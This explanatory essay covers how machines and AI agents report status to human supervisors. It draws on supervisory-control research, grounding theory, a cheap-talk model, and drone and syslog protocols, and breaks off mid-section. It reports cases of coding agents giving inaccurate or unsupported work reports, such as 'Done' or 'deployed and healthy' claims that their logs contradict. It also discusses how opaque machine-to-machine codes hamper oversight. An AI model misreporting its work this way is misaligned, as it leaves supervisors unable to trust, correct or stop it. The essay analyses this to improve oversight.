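# How machines report their status to human supervisors, and why the reports must be readable

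## What a status report is and what a supervisor needs from it

A status report is a message from a machine to the person responsible for it, giving the machine's state, progress, faults or needs. That person, the supervisor, sets the task, monitors the work and can correct or stop the machine. Operators of power stations, aircraft and undersea robots have used such messages for decades. More recently, supervisors have also begun to receive them from AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on a computer and then describe their work in ordinary language. The supervisor often cannot watch the work directly, or has no time to, so depends on the reports.

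*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He et al., 2026) describes a case from a collection of real conversations between software developers and coding agents, which are AI agents that write, run and change software. A developer asked an agent to work on a pull request (a proposed change to shared code, waiting for someone to accept it). The agent merged the changes, ran 225 tests without a failure, uploaded the result and reported "Done." But the pull request hadn't changed, because the agent had uploaded the result to a new branch, or line of versions, in the project's main repository, while the pull request followed a branch in a contributor's separate copy. The developer saw that the pull request still showed conflicts and challenged the report. The agent first tried another upload under the expected branch name, which didn't change the pull request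 either. It later found the contributor's copy and sent the merge there.

The merge and the tests were real, so a quick look at the work would have supported the report. Yang and colleagues note that developers now often hand off a task and come back to a report without following the steps in between. An agent that resumes the work in a later session may also rely on that report as its record of what happened, so a wrong "Done" can persist after the conversation ends.

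### What an AI agent is

A language model is a program, trained on a very large amount of text, that produces new text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. On its own it can only write. An AI agent is a language model connected to software tools. The model writes a request, such as a command to run, and the surrounding software carries it out and adds the result to the text from which the model continues. This cycle repeats, sometimes for hundreds of steps. A coding agent is an AI agent with tools for software work. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent's job as a mixture of editing files, running commands and talking with the developer.

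When such an agent finishes a task, the same model that chose the actions also writes the work report, an account in ordinary language of what the agent did. The model usually has a record of its actions to draw on, but nothing in the mechanism forces the report to agree with that record, whereas an older instrument such as a fuel gauge takes its reading from a float in the tank.

### Supervisory control

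This arrangement is much older than AI agents. From the 1960s, the engineer Thomas Sheridan and others studied it as supervisory control, named after the way a manager supervises staff. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984), the record of a workshop for the US National Research Council, describes how a manager gives general directives, and the staff work out the detailed actions and summarize what happened. In supervisory control, a computer does the staff's part. The simplest example in the record is an elevator operator who sees a passenger coming and presses the "door open" button to reverse the automatic closing. In a nuclear plant, automatic safeguards respond to extreme faults, while people take the follow-up actions and handle less threatening failures entirely themselves.

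Sheridan and Hennessy divide the supervisor's work into five steps. The supervisor plans, which includes deciding what to hand to the computer and when to shut it down; instructs the computer; monitors the automatic operation and makes small adjustments; intervenes when something needs to be stopped or taken over; and learns from the outcome for the next plan. Monitoring and adjusting form a fast loop, intervening and giving new instructions form a slower one, and learning feeds back into planning over a longer period still. A report has to arrive in time for the loop it serves. A message that arrives soon enough to improve next month's plan may be too late for anyone to stop a fault.

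Developers who use software agents seem to have arrived at something similar without the theory. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 experienced developers and found at least four forms of oversight: setting controls in advance, planning with the agent, monitoring in real time, and reviewing afterwards. The study is small and exploratory, but it suggests that supervision starts well before the final report. The researchers also found developers taking a shortcut by treating test results as a guarantee that code is correct. That shortcut would have failed in the pull request case, where all 225 tests passed but the delivery still went wrong.

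Sheridan and Hennessy's central point about the supervisor is that he or she "always sees and acts through the computer". They conclude that the supervisor may be unable to tell whether the computer is working in a closed loop, where it senses the effect of each action and corrects itself, or in an open loop, where it issues commands without checking the results. For example, an agent could have sent the word "Done" whether or not it had looked at the pull request after the upload.

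Sheridan and Hennessy distinguish the operator's judgment of a system's performance from the judgment of "its reports on its own performance". The two can differ, as they did when the merge was sound but the report was wrong. They add that perceived trustworthiness determines what operators do, whatever the actual trustworthiness. An operator who doubts the reports may spend much extra time checking low-level functions, and past some point will prefer to do the job by hand. The saving from automation then disappears, even if the machine was working correctly.

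### The levels of automation

How much a machine has to report is partly a design decision. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) sets out the options as a scale of ten levels of automation. According to *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, the scale was meant to counter the popular notion that a system is either automated or not.

At level 1 the person does everything. At level 2 the computer offers a full set of options, at level 3 a few, and at level 4 a single suggestion. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves. From level 6 upward the computer acts without waiting for approval, and the levels differ mainly in what it tells the person and when.

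| Level | What the computer does | What reaches the person |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Acts unless the person vetoes within a limited time | Notice before the action |
| 7 | Acts, then must report | An account after every action |
| 8 | Acts, and reports only on request | An answer, for a person who asks |
| 9 | Acts, and itself determines whether to report | Whatever the computer selects |
| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to the person | Nothing that the person can count on |

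The differences are clearest when no message arrives. At level 7, silence means the computer has not acted or the link has failed. At level 8, it means only that nobody has asked, and a supervisor who suspects nothing has little reason to ask. At level 9, the supervisor cannot tell whether nothing happened or something happened that the computer did not select for a report.

Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues argue in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (2011) that researchers have used the scale too broadly. The original table's title limited it to "a single elemental decisive step", but people later applied it to whole missions and teams. Johnson and colleagues also doubt that the levels form a rising order. They point out that whether starting an action matters more than reporting one depends on what the machine is starting and what it has to report. Sheridan himself later remarked that the descriptions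 "have been taken more seriously than were expected".

These objections seem right, and they apply to coding agents. A task that an agent completes alone and then reports is at about level 7 if we count it as one step, but it looks closer to level 9 if we count each command, because the model chooses which of its many actions to report. The objections don't affect one feature of the original three-page table, which the usual one-line summaries of the levels leave out. The table listed the person's functions beside the computer's and treated reporting as a separate function, with "request tell" for the person and "tell" for the computer. When Johnson and colleagues rework one level of the table, they attach to this function the designer's decisions about what to tell, when, to whom and how.

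### The kinds of message

What a machine should report depends on the decision the message serves. A state message gives a present condition, such as a battery's charge or whether a server is running. A progress message compares the work with the plan; Johnson and colleagues, writing about good teammates, give the example "I'm running late". An event message reports a development the supervisor may not have expected ("It has started to rain"). An alarm calls for immediate attention, so its designer has to decide how serious a condition must be to trigger it. A request for help hands a decision back to the person because the machine cannot continue or lacks permission to. A report of finished work compresses many steps into one message and usually arrives when the supervisor can only accept the result, reject it or look further.

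Problems arise when one kind of message is used in place of another. In another case from Yang and colleagues, an agent uploaded a fix and reported that the live service was "deployed and healthy". A health check had passed, but its result listed an older version of the software. Later checks showed that the old process was still running and the new build had not yet started. The agent had turned a correct state message about the old version into an account of finished work on the new one.

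Barnes, Lakhmani and colleagues (2019) observe in *Issues in Human‒Agent Communication*, a US Army Research Laboratory report, that human and machine must each know when to send the other information unprompted and when to ask for it. An alarm only works if the machine sends it unprompted. For the fine detail of a long task, it is often better for the supervisor to ask, provided they know there is something to ask about.

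### Fixed vocabulary, free text and the execution log

A status report can use a fixed vocabulary, which is a list of messages whose meanings the designers set in advance, or free text, which a person or program writes in ordinary language. A warning lamp is an example of the first and a work report of the second. Barnes and colleagues describe the tradeoff between them for people working with robots and software agents. Open-ended language is cumbersome for simple commands to a robot, and a small special vocabulary works better, but look-up tables and simple rules cannot handle more complicated exchanges. They also discuss a compromise called Controlled English, which restricts language to the terms of one domain, but they worry that it may fail when something new comes up. The same tradeoff applies to reports from the machine. Free text can describe a fault that the designers never imagined,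 which a fixed list may have no message for, but the exact meaning of its words is not set in advance.

The execution log is separate from both. The surrounding software, not the agent, writes it, recording the agent's actions as they happen. In the sessions that Tang and colleagues studied, the logs held the developer's requests, the agent's replies and traces of each tool call, such as a file edit or a command. A reader can therefore compare a report with the log. *AgentSWE* (2026), a test of coding agents that build other agents, compares the builders' final reports with their logs. In one case, an agent running on GPT-5.6 Sol reported that the final version of its program produced the required output for both development cases, but the log showed that the final file differed from every version the agent had run.

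An unfaithful claim is a statement in a work report that the log contradicts or does not support. Yang and colleagues found at least one in 37% of the 435 reports they sampled. However, a log shows only that a command ran, and the command may not have had its intended effect. *AgentSWE* cautions that a completed entry in a log of effects does not show that the files ended up in the right state. Logs are also long, and few developers will read through one for every task. Tang and colleagues cite a collection of 6,000 sessions with more than 355,000 tool calls, close to sixty a session. Sheridan and Hennessy foresaw much the same difficulty in 1984. They preferred to offer both direct access to the details and a summary through an intermediary that acts as "an honest and trustworthy broker".

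### Four requirements

Sheridan and Hennessy held that a system should ideally give its supervisor all the information appropriate to a particular decision and no more, in the most understandable form. Their ideal system would also alert the supervisor to conditions that may need attention and help in weighing possible actions. These ideas, and what they wrote about trust and intervention, lead to four requirements for a status report. It should be readable, sufficient for the supervisor's decision, accurate, and something the supervisor can respond to. A report can meet some of these requirements and fail the others.

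A status report is readable if the supervisor can work out what it commits the machine to. This takes both familiar words and common ground, the knowledge two parties share that lets one understand the other's messages. A code-checking tool called Biome printed the line "Checked 236 files in 144ms. No fixes applied." The line records that a check ran, and it can appear alongside errors, but a newcomer could easily take its plain English to mean that nothing needed fixing. A coding agent made this mistake after filtering the tool's output down to that line. It reported "All clean," and a later check found a formatting error. If the agent had shown the line next to its claim, as Yang and colleagues suggest, a developer who knew the tool could have caught the mistake.

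How much a status report should include depends on the decision the supervisor has to make. Researchers grade reports by transparency level, based on whether the machine shows only its present state and plan, or also its reasons, or also its forecast of what will follow. In one case, an agent rebuilt a plugin (an add-on) for the program OpenCode and tested its startup. The test passed in 19 milliseconds, but it used a mock client, a stand-in for the real program, and never touched OpenCode's actual services. The agent reported that the plugin "should start normally", and it hung on the user's next attempt. A report that the startup test had passed, with no further detail, would have been true but useless for deciding whether to rely on the plugin. Yang and colleagues propose a report barely longer than the agent's, which gives the 19-millisecond result, mentions the mock client, and adds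 that startup in OpenCode "remains to be checked".

The simplest requirement of a status report is accuracy. After creating four new to-do files, an agent reported that the number of pending items had risen from 6 to 14, when the folder actually held 10. The agent had saved the four files properly, so the error did little harm, but the wrong total had also gone into a project file that tracks the work. When the user asked how the total had jumped so suddenly, the agent recounted the items in the folder and corrected the project file.

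That exchange depended on the remaining requirement, that a supervisor be able to respond to a report with a question, a correction or a stop. Level 6 of the old scale doesn't fully meet it. The computer is supposed to inform the person "in plenty of time to stop it", yet Johnson and colleagues noticed that the table lists no stop function. A supervisor of a machine built strictly to that table would receive a clear and truthful warning and have no way to act on it. Even when a stop function exists, a report can come too late. If an agent reports that it has deleted a database, the supervisor can ask questions but can't stop the deletion, so the agent has to report actions that nobody can undo before it takes them.

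## The theoretical case for reports people can read

A machine may record its state in full while its supervisor learns nothing, because the record is in a code the supervisor doesn't know or in a place they have no reason to look. Psychologists who study conversation and engineers who study automation have explained how this happens. Most of their arguments predate AI agents, and the arguments give different reasons for making reports readable, some stronger than others.

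### Common ground

People do not assume they have been understood just because they have spoken. *Grounding in Communication* (Clark and Brennan, 1991) splits each contribution to a conversation into a presentation, in which one person says something, and an acceptance, in which the other gives evidence of having understood it. In one example, Alan asks Barbara whether she and her husband have a car. She replies "have a car?", he says "yeah", and she then answers "no". On this account, Alan had not fully asked his question until Barbara showed that she had understood it.

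Clark and Brennan call this process grounding. It continues until both people believe that the listener has understood well enough "for current purposes", so the standard depends on what they are trying to do. People also want positive evidence of understanding, not just the absence of a complaint. When callers to British directory enquiries heard a telephone number, they repeated it word for word more than 70% of the time.

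The reader of a work report, like the reader of an email, usually isn't there when the agent writes it and can't show understanding or confusion partway through. Clark and Brennan note that people try to do more in one turn when changing speakers is difficult, which makes their messages longer. The effort of writing limits how much people add, but a language model can add another page with almost no effort, leaving the reader with more to read. *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) lists habits that earlier research found harmful to grounding, including overly long responses and leaving the person to do most of the work of reaching a shared understanding.

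Clark and Brennan observe that people often describe something a second way to check that they mean the same thing. This technique would have helped in the pull request case, where the agent reported "Done" after uploading its work to the wrong place. If the agent had written that it had uploaded the merge to a new branch in the main repository, the developer could have seen that they meant different destinations.

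*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) treats the size of the vocabulary the two sides should share as a tradeoff between the one-time effort of building common ground and the effort each later message takes. Scuba divers agree on a small set of hand signs, each with one precise meaning, because ambiguity under water is dangerous. American Sign Language takes years to learn and is as ambiguous and open-ended as spoken languages, but people can use it to discuss anything.

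*Cooperation in Human and Machine Agents* (Burgess, 2026) gives an example of what a limited vocabulary cannot express. One machine has the commands send, receive, seek, forward and back, while another has only put, get and append. "Append" translates into seek, forward and send, but the second machine has no command for "seek" alone, so the translation works in only one direction. Similarly, a supervisor who sees a green lamp may be unable to tell which of many conditions inside the machine lit it.

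A small code is no help to someone who has learned a different one. In *Social Order and Adaptability in Animal and Human Cultures*, Feltovich, Bradshaw and colleagues quote an example about two cars approaching a narrow bridge from opposite ends. A Mexican driver who flashes the headlights means "I got here first", while a British driver means that the other car should go ahead. Both drivers know the signal, but they may still collide because they learned different meanings for it. In ordinary language, a sender can at least try another explanation. But Burgess warns that extra words eventually make matters worse, and that neither side can tell when this has happened without a dialogue. The argument from common ground therefore supports a fixed vocabulary for urgent conditions that designers can foresee, free text for the rest, and a way for the supervisor to ask what either kind of report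 means.

### Feedback

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explains why a supervisor can't do without reports by watching the machine closely. Designers automate a process because the computer controls it better than a person would, then ask a person to check that the computer is working properly. Vigilance experiments had shown that even a highly motivated person can't keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Making operators keep a log is a weak remedy, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. And if a computer weighs more factors than a person can, and faster, nobody can check its decisions as it makes them, so Bainbridge concludes that the human monitor has "an impossible task".

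Bainbridge argues that if a person must still monitor the details, the computer has to make its decisions by methods and at a rate the person can follow, even when another method would be technically more efficient. This requirement goes beyond readable reports because it restricts how the machine may work. Without that restriction, an operator who disagrees with the computer can't trace its decisions back to the point of disagreement and can only judge whether the results seem acceptable, which is roughly what a developer does after handing a task to a coding agent.

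Automatic control can also hide a fault by correcting for it. Norman (1989), in *The "Problem" of Automation*, describes an airliner that was losing fuel from one wing. The autopilot kept the plane level by slowly turning the control wheel. This was a visible sign of the problem, but none of the three crew members noticed it. The second officer did mention that the level in one tank was falling although the engines were drawing from another. The captain then saw the turned wheel, and the crew found that the plane was about 2,000 pounds out of balance. When Norman took part in an informal repeat of the incident in a simulator, the second officer missed the wheel again, despite having read the accident report.

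Norman then imagines that the captain had handed the controls to the first officer instead of the autopilot. The first officer would probably have said something like "I seem to be correcting this thing more and more". The captain isn't flying the plane in either case, but hears about the problem only when the first officer is flying. Norman concludes that the trouble is caused by the lack of feedback, not by automation itself. A 1979 commuter plane crash supports this, since automation played no part in it. The captain became incapacitated during the approach to landing, but the silence gave no warning because the captain had rarely acknowledged the first officer's callouts anyway.

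Norman thinks designers leave out feedback because the automation doesn't need it. They finish their task when the device works, and nobody misses the feedback until something unexpected happens.

*Ten challenges for making automation a team player in joint human-agent activity* (Klein, Woods and colleagues, 2004) turns these complaints into requirements. They argue that people who work together must be able to predict and redirect one another, must maintain common ground, and must keep a tacit agreement to cooperate, which includes telling the others if they drop out. A machine should therefore make its state, intentions and next actions obvious to its human supervisors. Klein and colleagues recall that the most automated flight decks often left pilots wondering what the system was doing, why, and what it would do next, three questions that correspond closely to the transparency levels.

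Displaying information isn't enough, because the display doesn't show whether anyone has taken it in. During an army exercise that Klein and colleagues observed, a critical event appeared on a large shared display. The brigade commander couldn't tell whether a particular staff member had seen it, so he called that person to make sure.

Klein and colleagues also doubt that more alarms would solve the problem. An alarm with a rigid threshold tends to sound either too early, and so too often, or too late for anyone to act. The crew of the leaking airliner needed a message that the autopilot was working unusually hard, well before it reached its limit. In 1989 Norman thought that nobody knew how to build a machine that could make such remarks in general, because it would have to monitor its own monitoring. A language model can now write a sentence like the first officer's about almost any task,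 but it is still difficult to get it to do so at the right moment and only when the sentence is true.

Even good feedback helps only if someone reads it. In a later essay on automated cars, Norman wrote that automation is most dangerous when it is "mostly there", because supervisors become complacent. A person who has read several hundred accurate reports may no longer be reading carefully when the first bad one arrives.

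### Trust matched to reliability

Since nobody can check everything, a supervisor has to decide when to rely on the machine. In *Trust in automation* (2004), Lee and See define trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the person is uncertain and has something to lose. Reliance is a behavior, and it doesn't always follow from trust. For example, an operator may trust a system but have no time to switch it on. The reverse probably also happens, as when a busy developer accepts a report they don't really trust because checking it would take all afternoon.

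Lee and See want trust to match what the machine can do, and they describe several ways it may not. Poor calibration means that trust is too high or too low overall. Poor resolution means that large differences in the machine's ability produce only small differences in trust. Poor specificity means that a person trusts or distrusts the whole system without separating its functions. Suppose an agent gets 98% of text edits right but only 70% of deployments, and ends every task with the same confident "Done". A supervisor who sees equal numbers of both will learn to expect success 84% of the time, which is correct on average but leads the supervisor to check the edits too much and the deployments too little.

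A report can help by giving evidence specific to each claim, such as the version number that a deployment check returned. This is a good argument for sufficient and accurate reports but a weaker one for readable reports, because readable wording can also make people trust the machine more than they should. Lee and See cite research in which people responded to software much as they respond to other people. Dominant users tended to prefer a program that used phrases such as "You should definitely do this", while submissive users preferred "Perhaps you should do this". Their preferences depended on whether the wording matched their personality, not on whether the advice was right. Klein and colleagues add that people often work out what a teammate is thinking by considering how they themselves would think, and that this usually works badly with machines. A fluent report in the first person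 makes it easy to assume that the machine thinks as a person would.

### Plans and accounts

The anthropologist Lucy Suchman raised a different problem in *Plans and Situated Actions* (1987). She argued that people use a plan to prepare, then respond to whatever they meet. The plan doesn't control what they do in the way that a program controls a computer. A canoeist above a set of rapids may plan a route between the rocks, but once in the water relies on skill and responds to the current. Afterwards the canoeist can describe the descent as a series of steps, but the description will probably be more orderly than the descent was.

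Suchman's evidence came from filming people using a photocopier with a computerized help system. The system could detect only a few of their actions, such as pressing a button, and it interpreted these according to a plan its designers had written. Sometimes it registered a user's mistake as a correct step and displayed the next instruction, which the user took as a sign that they had done the last step properly. By Clark and Brennan's account, this was a reasonable inference, because a relevant next turn in a conversation is usually excellent evidence of understanding.

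For status reports, this means that a plan is a limited forecast and a work report is an account put together afterwards. This matters less for a machine that runs a fixed script, because the script controls its actions and a supervisor can read it as a forecast. An AI agent's written plan is only text that the model continues from, so the agent may depart from it at any step. Its work report may then present dead ends and lucky guesses as intended steps. The records of coding agents make it possible to test whether this happens. Tidy accounts are still useful because few supervisors want to read about every dead end, but Suchman's argument suggests that a report should mention where the work departed from the plan, and that a supervisor shouldn't take a tidy account as evidence that the work went smoothly.

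### When a supervisor can believe a report

The senders discussed so far might be unclear, silent or too tidy, but they had no reason to mislead. Dafoe and colleagues point out that communication generally gets harder as the two sides' preferences diverge. The economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out how much harder in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982).

In the standard example of their model, the true state is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. It could represent the quality of a finished piece of work. The sender knows the number and sends a message that the receiver can't check. Sending the message doesn't itself affect either side's loss. The receiver then chooses a number as its action, and its loss is the squared difference between that action and the true state. The sender's loss is the squared difference between the action and a target,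 which is the true state plus a bias, here 0.05. So the receiver wants to rate the work correctly, and the sender wants a rating that is slightly too high.

Even this small disagreement rules out exact reports. If the receiver believed every figure, a sender whose work was worth 0.60 would report 0.65. A receiver who expected this would subtract 0.05, and the sender would then have reason to add more. A stable arrangement (an equilibrium, in which neither side gains by changing its behavior) has to use a few broad grades. The receiver responds to each grade with the midpoint of the range it covers.

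A sender on the boundary between two grades must be indifferent between them, because otherwise senders close to the boundary would switch. At a boundary *t*, the sender's preferred action is *t* + 0.05, so this value must lie halfway between the midpoints of the two grades. Each grade is therefore wider than the one below it by four times the bias, or 0.2. Three grades with widths *w*, *w* + 0.2 and *w* + 0.4 fill the range from 0 to 1 when *w* is about 0.133. Four grades would need a total width of more than 1.2, so three is the maximum.

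| Grade | True states it covers | Width | Receiver's action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0 to 0.133 | 0.133 | 0.067 |
| Middle | 0.133 to 0.467 | 0.333 | 0.300 |
| High | 0.467 to 1 | 0.533 | 0.733 |

The high grade is therefore vaguer, covering more than half of all possible work, from below average to perfect, while the low grade is fairly precise. The receiver can believe a low grade because a sender who wants to look better has little reason to send it falsely.

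These grades still help the receiver, whose average squared error is about 0.016, compared with 0.083 if there were no message. But if the receiver let the sender choose the action, the error would be the square of the bias, 0.05, which is 0.0025. With a bias this small, a supervisor who can't check anything would do better to hand over the decision than to base it on the reports. The number of grades falls as the bias grows. There can be seven at a bias of 0.01, and from 0.25 upward no message carries any information. These are the best cases, since there is always another equilibrium in which the receiver ignores every message.

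The model only partly fits a trained machine. An upward bias is plausible even if nobody intended it, because if graders judge an agent's work partly by its report, training will favor reports that make the work look good. However, the sender in the model knows the true state, whereas the agent in the pull request case apparently hadn't looked. The receiver in the model also knows the size of the bias and allows for it, but few supervisors could quantify it. A receiver who takes reports at face value gets precise, overly favorable claims rather than broad grades, which is closer to the unfaithful claims that Yang and colleagues found in work reports.

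Two other assumptions matter because people can change them. The model takes the bias as fixed, but designers may be able to reduce it through training. It also assumes that the supervisor cannot check a message, but a supervisor with an execution log can, though this takes time. Dafoe and colleagues note that a message can be credible despite conflicting interests if sending it takes effort or resources, just as a good grade is evidence of a student's ability. A test result that an agent could only have obtained by doing the work properly might serve the same purpose, and the Crawford and Sobel example suggests that supervisors should ask for such a result mainly when the news is good.

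### The case against human language

Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Why do AI agents communicate in human language?*, argue that ordinary language is a poor medium for machines. A language model represents the state of a task as long lists of numbers. To write a sentence, it has to turn these into words from a finite vocabulary. Many different internal states can produce the same sentence, so another model that reads it can't recover the original state. Zhou and colleagues take the expected squared distance between the sender's state and the state that the reader reconstructs, and add it up over all the messages in an exchange. They conclude that current systems can't bring this total to zero. They would prefer agents to exchange structured messages made of numbers, a form of what researchers often call neuralese.

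The loss is real, but the argument does not show that it matters, because a sum of squared distances grows with every message whether or not the differences affect what the agents do. A reader rarely needs the sender's whole state. Someone who asks whether the tests passed needs one fact, which a short sentence can convey without any loss that matters. Agents can also correct a misunderstanding by looking at the shared files or by asking, much as Barbara did. Zhou and colleagues also cite a study in which agents described tasks as complete without having carried them out. That is a serious fault, but an agent could just as easily send a false list of numbers.

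Their case is strongest for rapid exchanges between machines that nobody needs to follow. Dafoe and colleagues likewise expect that people usually won't be able to readily interpret the common ground between machines, and experiments with wordless messages have measured gains in speed. Zhou and colleagues accept that ordinary language has "irreplaceable advantages" where people are involved, because people can read it and use it to find faults. The obvious compromise is to let machines use any code with each other and require ordinary language only in messages to the supervisor.

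This works for an autopilot and a rudder, whose signals have a fixed meaning that engineers can look up. It works less well for a team of AI agents, because the agent that writes the final report may know about the work only through messages from the others. Burgess argues that misunderstandings multiply along a chain of agents, and that each intermediate agent may distort what it passes on. If each handover preserves the meaning 95% of the time, independently of the others, five handovers preserve it only 77% of the time. When the messages are in words, a supervisor who doubts the report can read back along the chain to find where the meaning changed. If they are in neuralese, the supervisor can't check the report this way, even though the log still holds every message.

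To solve this, Zhou and colleagues propose translating internal states into ordinary language in a way that could be reversed without loss. But they also argue that language can't capture those states without loss, so it isn't clear how such a translation could exist. A less ambitious solution is to apply Bainbridge's rule to the messages as well as the decisions. Agents would then use ordinary language, or a code with published meanings, wherever a supervisor might need to trace a fault or step in, even if this made them slower. Those places are hard to choose in advance. For example, it might seem that only machines will need to read a coding agent's notes to itself, but a developer may need them to find out why the next session started from a false "Done".

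## Status protocols already in use, from drones to AI agents

Engineers have used codes with published meanings for decades. Network equipment, drones and spacecraft report to people through them, and AI agents now have a few too. Software can turn a published code into words, so it makes little difference whether a machine sends "emergency" or the number 6. It matters more who set the meanings, what triggers a message, what the supervisor can send back, and what the code cannot express.

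### Syslog's eight grades

Computers and network equipment use the Syslog protocol to send records of events to a central store. *The Syslog Protocol* (Gerhards, 2009) defines its current form. A message starts with a number in angle brackets, then gives details such as the time and the sender's name, and usually ends with free text. In one example, the number is 34 and the text is "'su root' failed for lonvick on /dev/pts/8". The text means that a user called lonvick tried and failed to gain administrator powers.

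The number encodes the part of the system that produced the message and a severity grade, where lower grades are more serious. The sender multiplies the code for the part by 8 and adds the grade, so 34 stands for part 4 (security) and grade 2 (critical).

| Grade | Name | Definition |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Emergency | Nobody can use the system |
| 1 | Alert | Someone must act at once |
| 2 | Critical | None beyond the name |
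| 3 | Error | None beyond the name |
| 4 | Warning | None beyond the name |
| 5 | Notice | Nothing wrong, but worth noting |
| 6 | Informational | For information |
| 7 | Debug | For people testing the software |

The definitions of grades 2 to 4 only repeat their names, and companies have interpreted them differently. SolarWinds' *Syslog message priorities*, a guide for users of network monitoring software, gives the loss of a main internet connection as an example of "critical" and the loss of a backup connection as an example of "alert". It advises users to fix critical problems first, which reverses the order of the grades. SonicWall, which makes network security equipment, uses "critical" for a failure in a secondary system. A "critical" message could therefore mean that either the main system or the backup is down, depending on whose definition is used.

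The grades aren't a binding part of the standard. Gerhards warns that they are "very subjective" and that a receiver shouldn't assume all senders define them alike. The specification lists the grades, but each program's developer decides which events trigger a message and how serious each one is.

Syslog is a one-way protocol without acknowledgments. The sender doesn't find out whether a message arrived, and a supervisor who wants to ask a question or stop the machine needs another channel. Syslog also doesn't require a machine to send anything at regular intervals, so a supervisor can't tell from syslog alone whether a quiet machine is healthy, switched off or cut off from the network.

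The design does allow for trouble in other ways. Every receiver must accept messages up to at least 480 bytes long, and Gerhards recommends keeping troubleshooting messages within that size, because one small packet is more likely to get through a failing network than two fragments. The most important facts should come first in case a receiver cuts off the end. A sender can state how accurate its clock is, but should do so only if the accuracy is actually known, and by default should give no figure. A similar rule for work reports would have barred an agent from reporting "Done" when it hadn't looked at the pull request.

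Later designers borrowed the grades. The Robot Operating System (ROS), a widely used collection of software for robots, has a text message with the same eight names and numbers. One of the main protocols for AI agents uses the names without the numbers in its log messages. Reusing the list makes it easier for existing software to sort messages by severity, but it doesn't ensure that senders mean the same thing by "critical".

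### MAVLink's heartbeat

MAVLink is a protocol for messages between small drones, their onboard devices, and the ground stations from which people supervise them. Each component regularly broadcasts a HEARTBEAT message so that the others can tell when it has disconnected. According to MAVLink's *Heartbeat/Connection Protocol*, a component on a radio link typically sends this message once a second, and the others treat it as disconnected after four or five messages in a row are missed. The exact figures depend on the link. At these values, a supervisor learns within about five seconds that a drone's messages have stopped arriving, but not whether it has crashed, lost its radio or flown out of range.

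This works only if a faulty component stops sending heartbeats. A programmer could easily put the heartbeat in a separate thread, a part of the program that runs independently of the rest, and that thread might keep sending messages after the flight software had frozen. MAVLink's developers warn against this and tell programmers not to send a heartbeat from a component in a faulted state.

A heartbeat also describes the sender. Its content takes up nine bytes, each a number from 0 to 255. Suppose a ground station receives 3, 0, 0, 0, 2, 3, 217, 5, 3. Decoding these numbers requires the position of each field, which appears in program code that ROS distributes, and the tables of meanings that MAVLink publishes.

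| Bytes | Field | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | Custom mode | 3 | Depends on the autopilot software |
| 5 | Vehicle type | 2 | Quadrotor (four rotors) |
| 6 | Autopilot | 3 | ArduPilot |
| 7 | Base mode | 217 | Several settings added together |
| 8 | System status | 5 | Critical: in a failsafe mode, but able to navigate |
| 9 | MAVLink version | 3 | Version of the message format |

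The base mode is a sum of flags. Each possible flag is twice the one before it, so each total matches only one set of flags. Here 217 is 128 (the motors are enabled), plus 64 (remote control is on), 16 (the drone stabilizes itself), 8 (it follows set waypoints) and 1 (it has a custom mode). In words, a quadrotor running ArduPilot has its motors enabled and has entered a failsafe mode, a fallback for when something goes wrong, but can still navigate. A ground station can display that sentence, so the supervisor doesn't need to see the numbers.

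The decoding depends on details that are easy to get wrong. MAVLink's published table of fields lists the vehicle type first, but the transmitted message starts with the custom mode. Someone who decoded the same nine bytes in the table's order would conclude that the vehicle was a coaxial helicopter with its motors disabled. The name of flag 1 suggests that a custom mode is in use, but its official description is "Reserved for future use". The custom mode's value, 3 in this example, is not defined in MAVLink's tables because the makers of each autopilot define their own.

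The status field has nine possible values: uninitialized, starting up, calibrating, on standby, active, critical, emergency, powering off and terminating flight. "Emergency" means the drone has lost control of some or all of its airframe and is going down. "Active" means the motors are engaged, though the drone may still be on the ground. A separate message reports whether it has landed.

The heartbeat can't show why the drone entered its failsafe mode or what it will do next. The supervisor has to look for the cause in other messages. One of them, SYS_STATUS, lists which sensors are present, which are switched on and which are healthy. It also gives the battery charge as a percentage, or −1 if the autopilot doesn't send the charge. That is a good precaution, because a blank or a zero could be mistaken for a reading. A later field, for the ignition voltage of a fuel engine, is clumsier. It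 uses zero to mean "unknown", so a drone whose voltage really is zero has to report 0.0001 instead.

A sender can report anything without a code in STATUSTEXT, a message of up to 50 characters with a severity grade. Longer text can be split over several messages, but the developers ask programmers to save STATUSTEXT for important status and errors because it uses a lot of the link's capacity. The grades are now the same as syslog's, but an early definition of the message in Mbed's *mavlink_msg_statustext.h* used the reverse order, with 0 for information and 255 for a critical fault. A ground station that applied the new meanings to an old drone could show routine information as an emergency, and at least one ground station program includes code to correct the grades of older vehicles. MAVLink's grades for text messages and its states for vehicles still run in opposite directions. "Critical"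 is grade 2 for a text message but state 5 for a vehicle, and "emergency" is grade 0 but state 6.

Unlike syslog, MAVLink gives the supervisor a way to respond. From a ground station, a person can change the drone's mode, disable its motors, send a new mission or ask for a particular message. The ground station has to send heartbeats too, because a drone that doesn't detect one may stop sending everything except its own heartbeats. The developers have also had to improve the drone's answers. In 2022 they replaced a message for setting the drone's home position, the place it returns to, because the newer command lets a ground station detect that the setting has failed. In September 2026 they retired a report on the state of the radio links, noting that it had "no consumers", meaning that no program was reading it.

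### How a spacecraft acknowledges a command

ECSS, a joint effort of the European Space Agency, national space agencies and European industry, goes much further with acknowledgments in *Telemetry and telecommand packet utilization* (2016). This standard covers the messages people on the ground use to monitor and control a spacecraft. It divides the handling of each command into stages, each with its own report.

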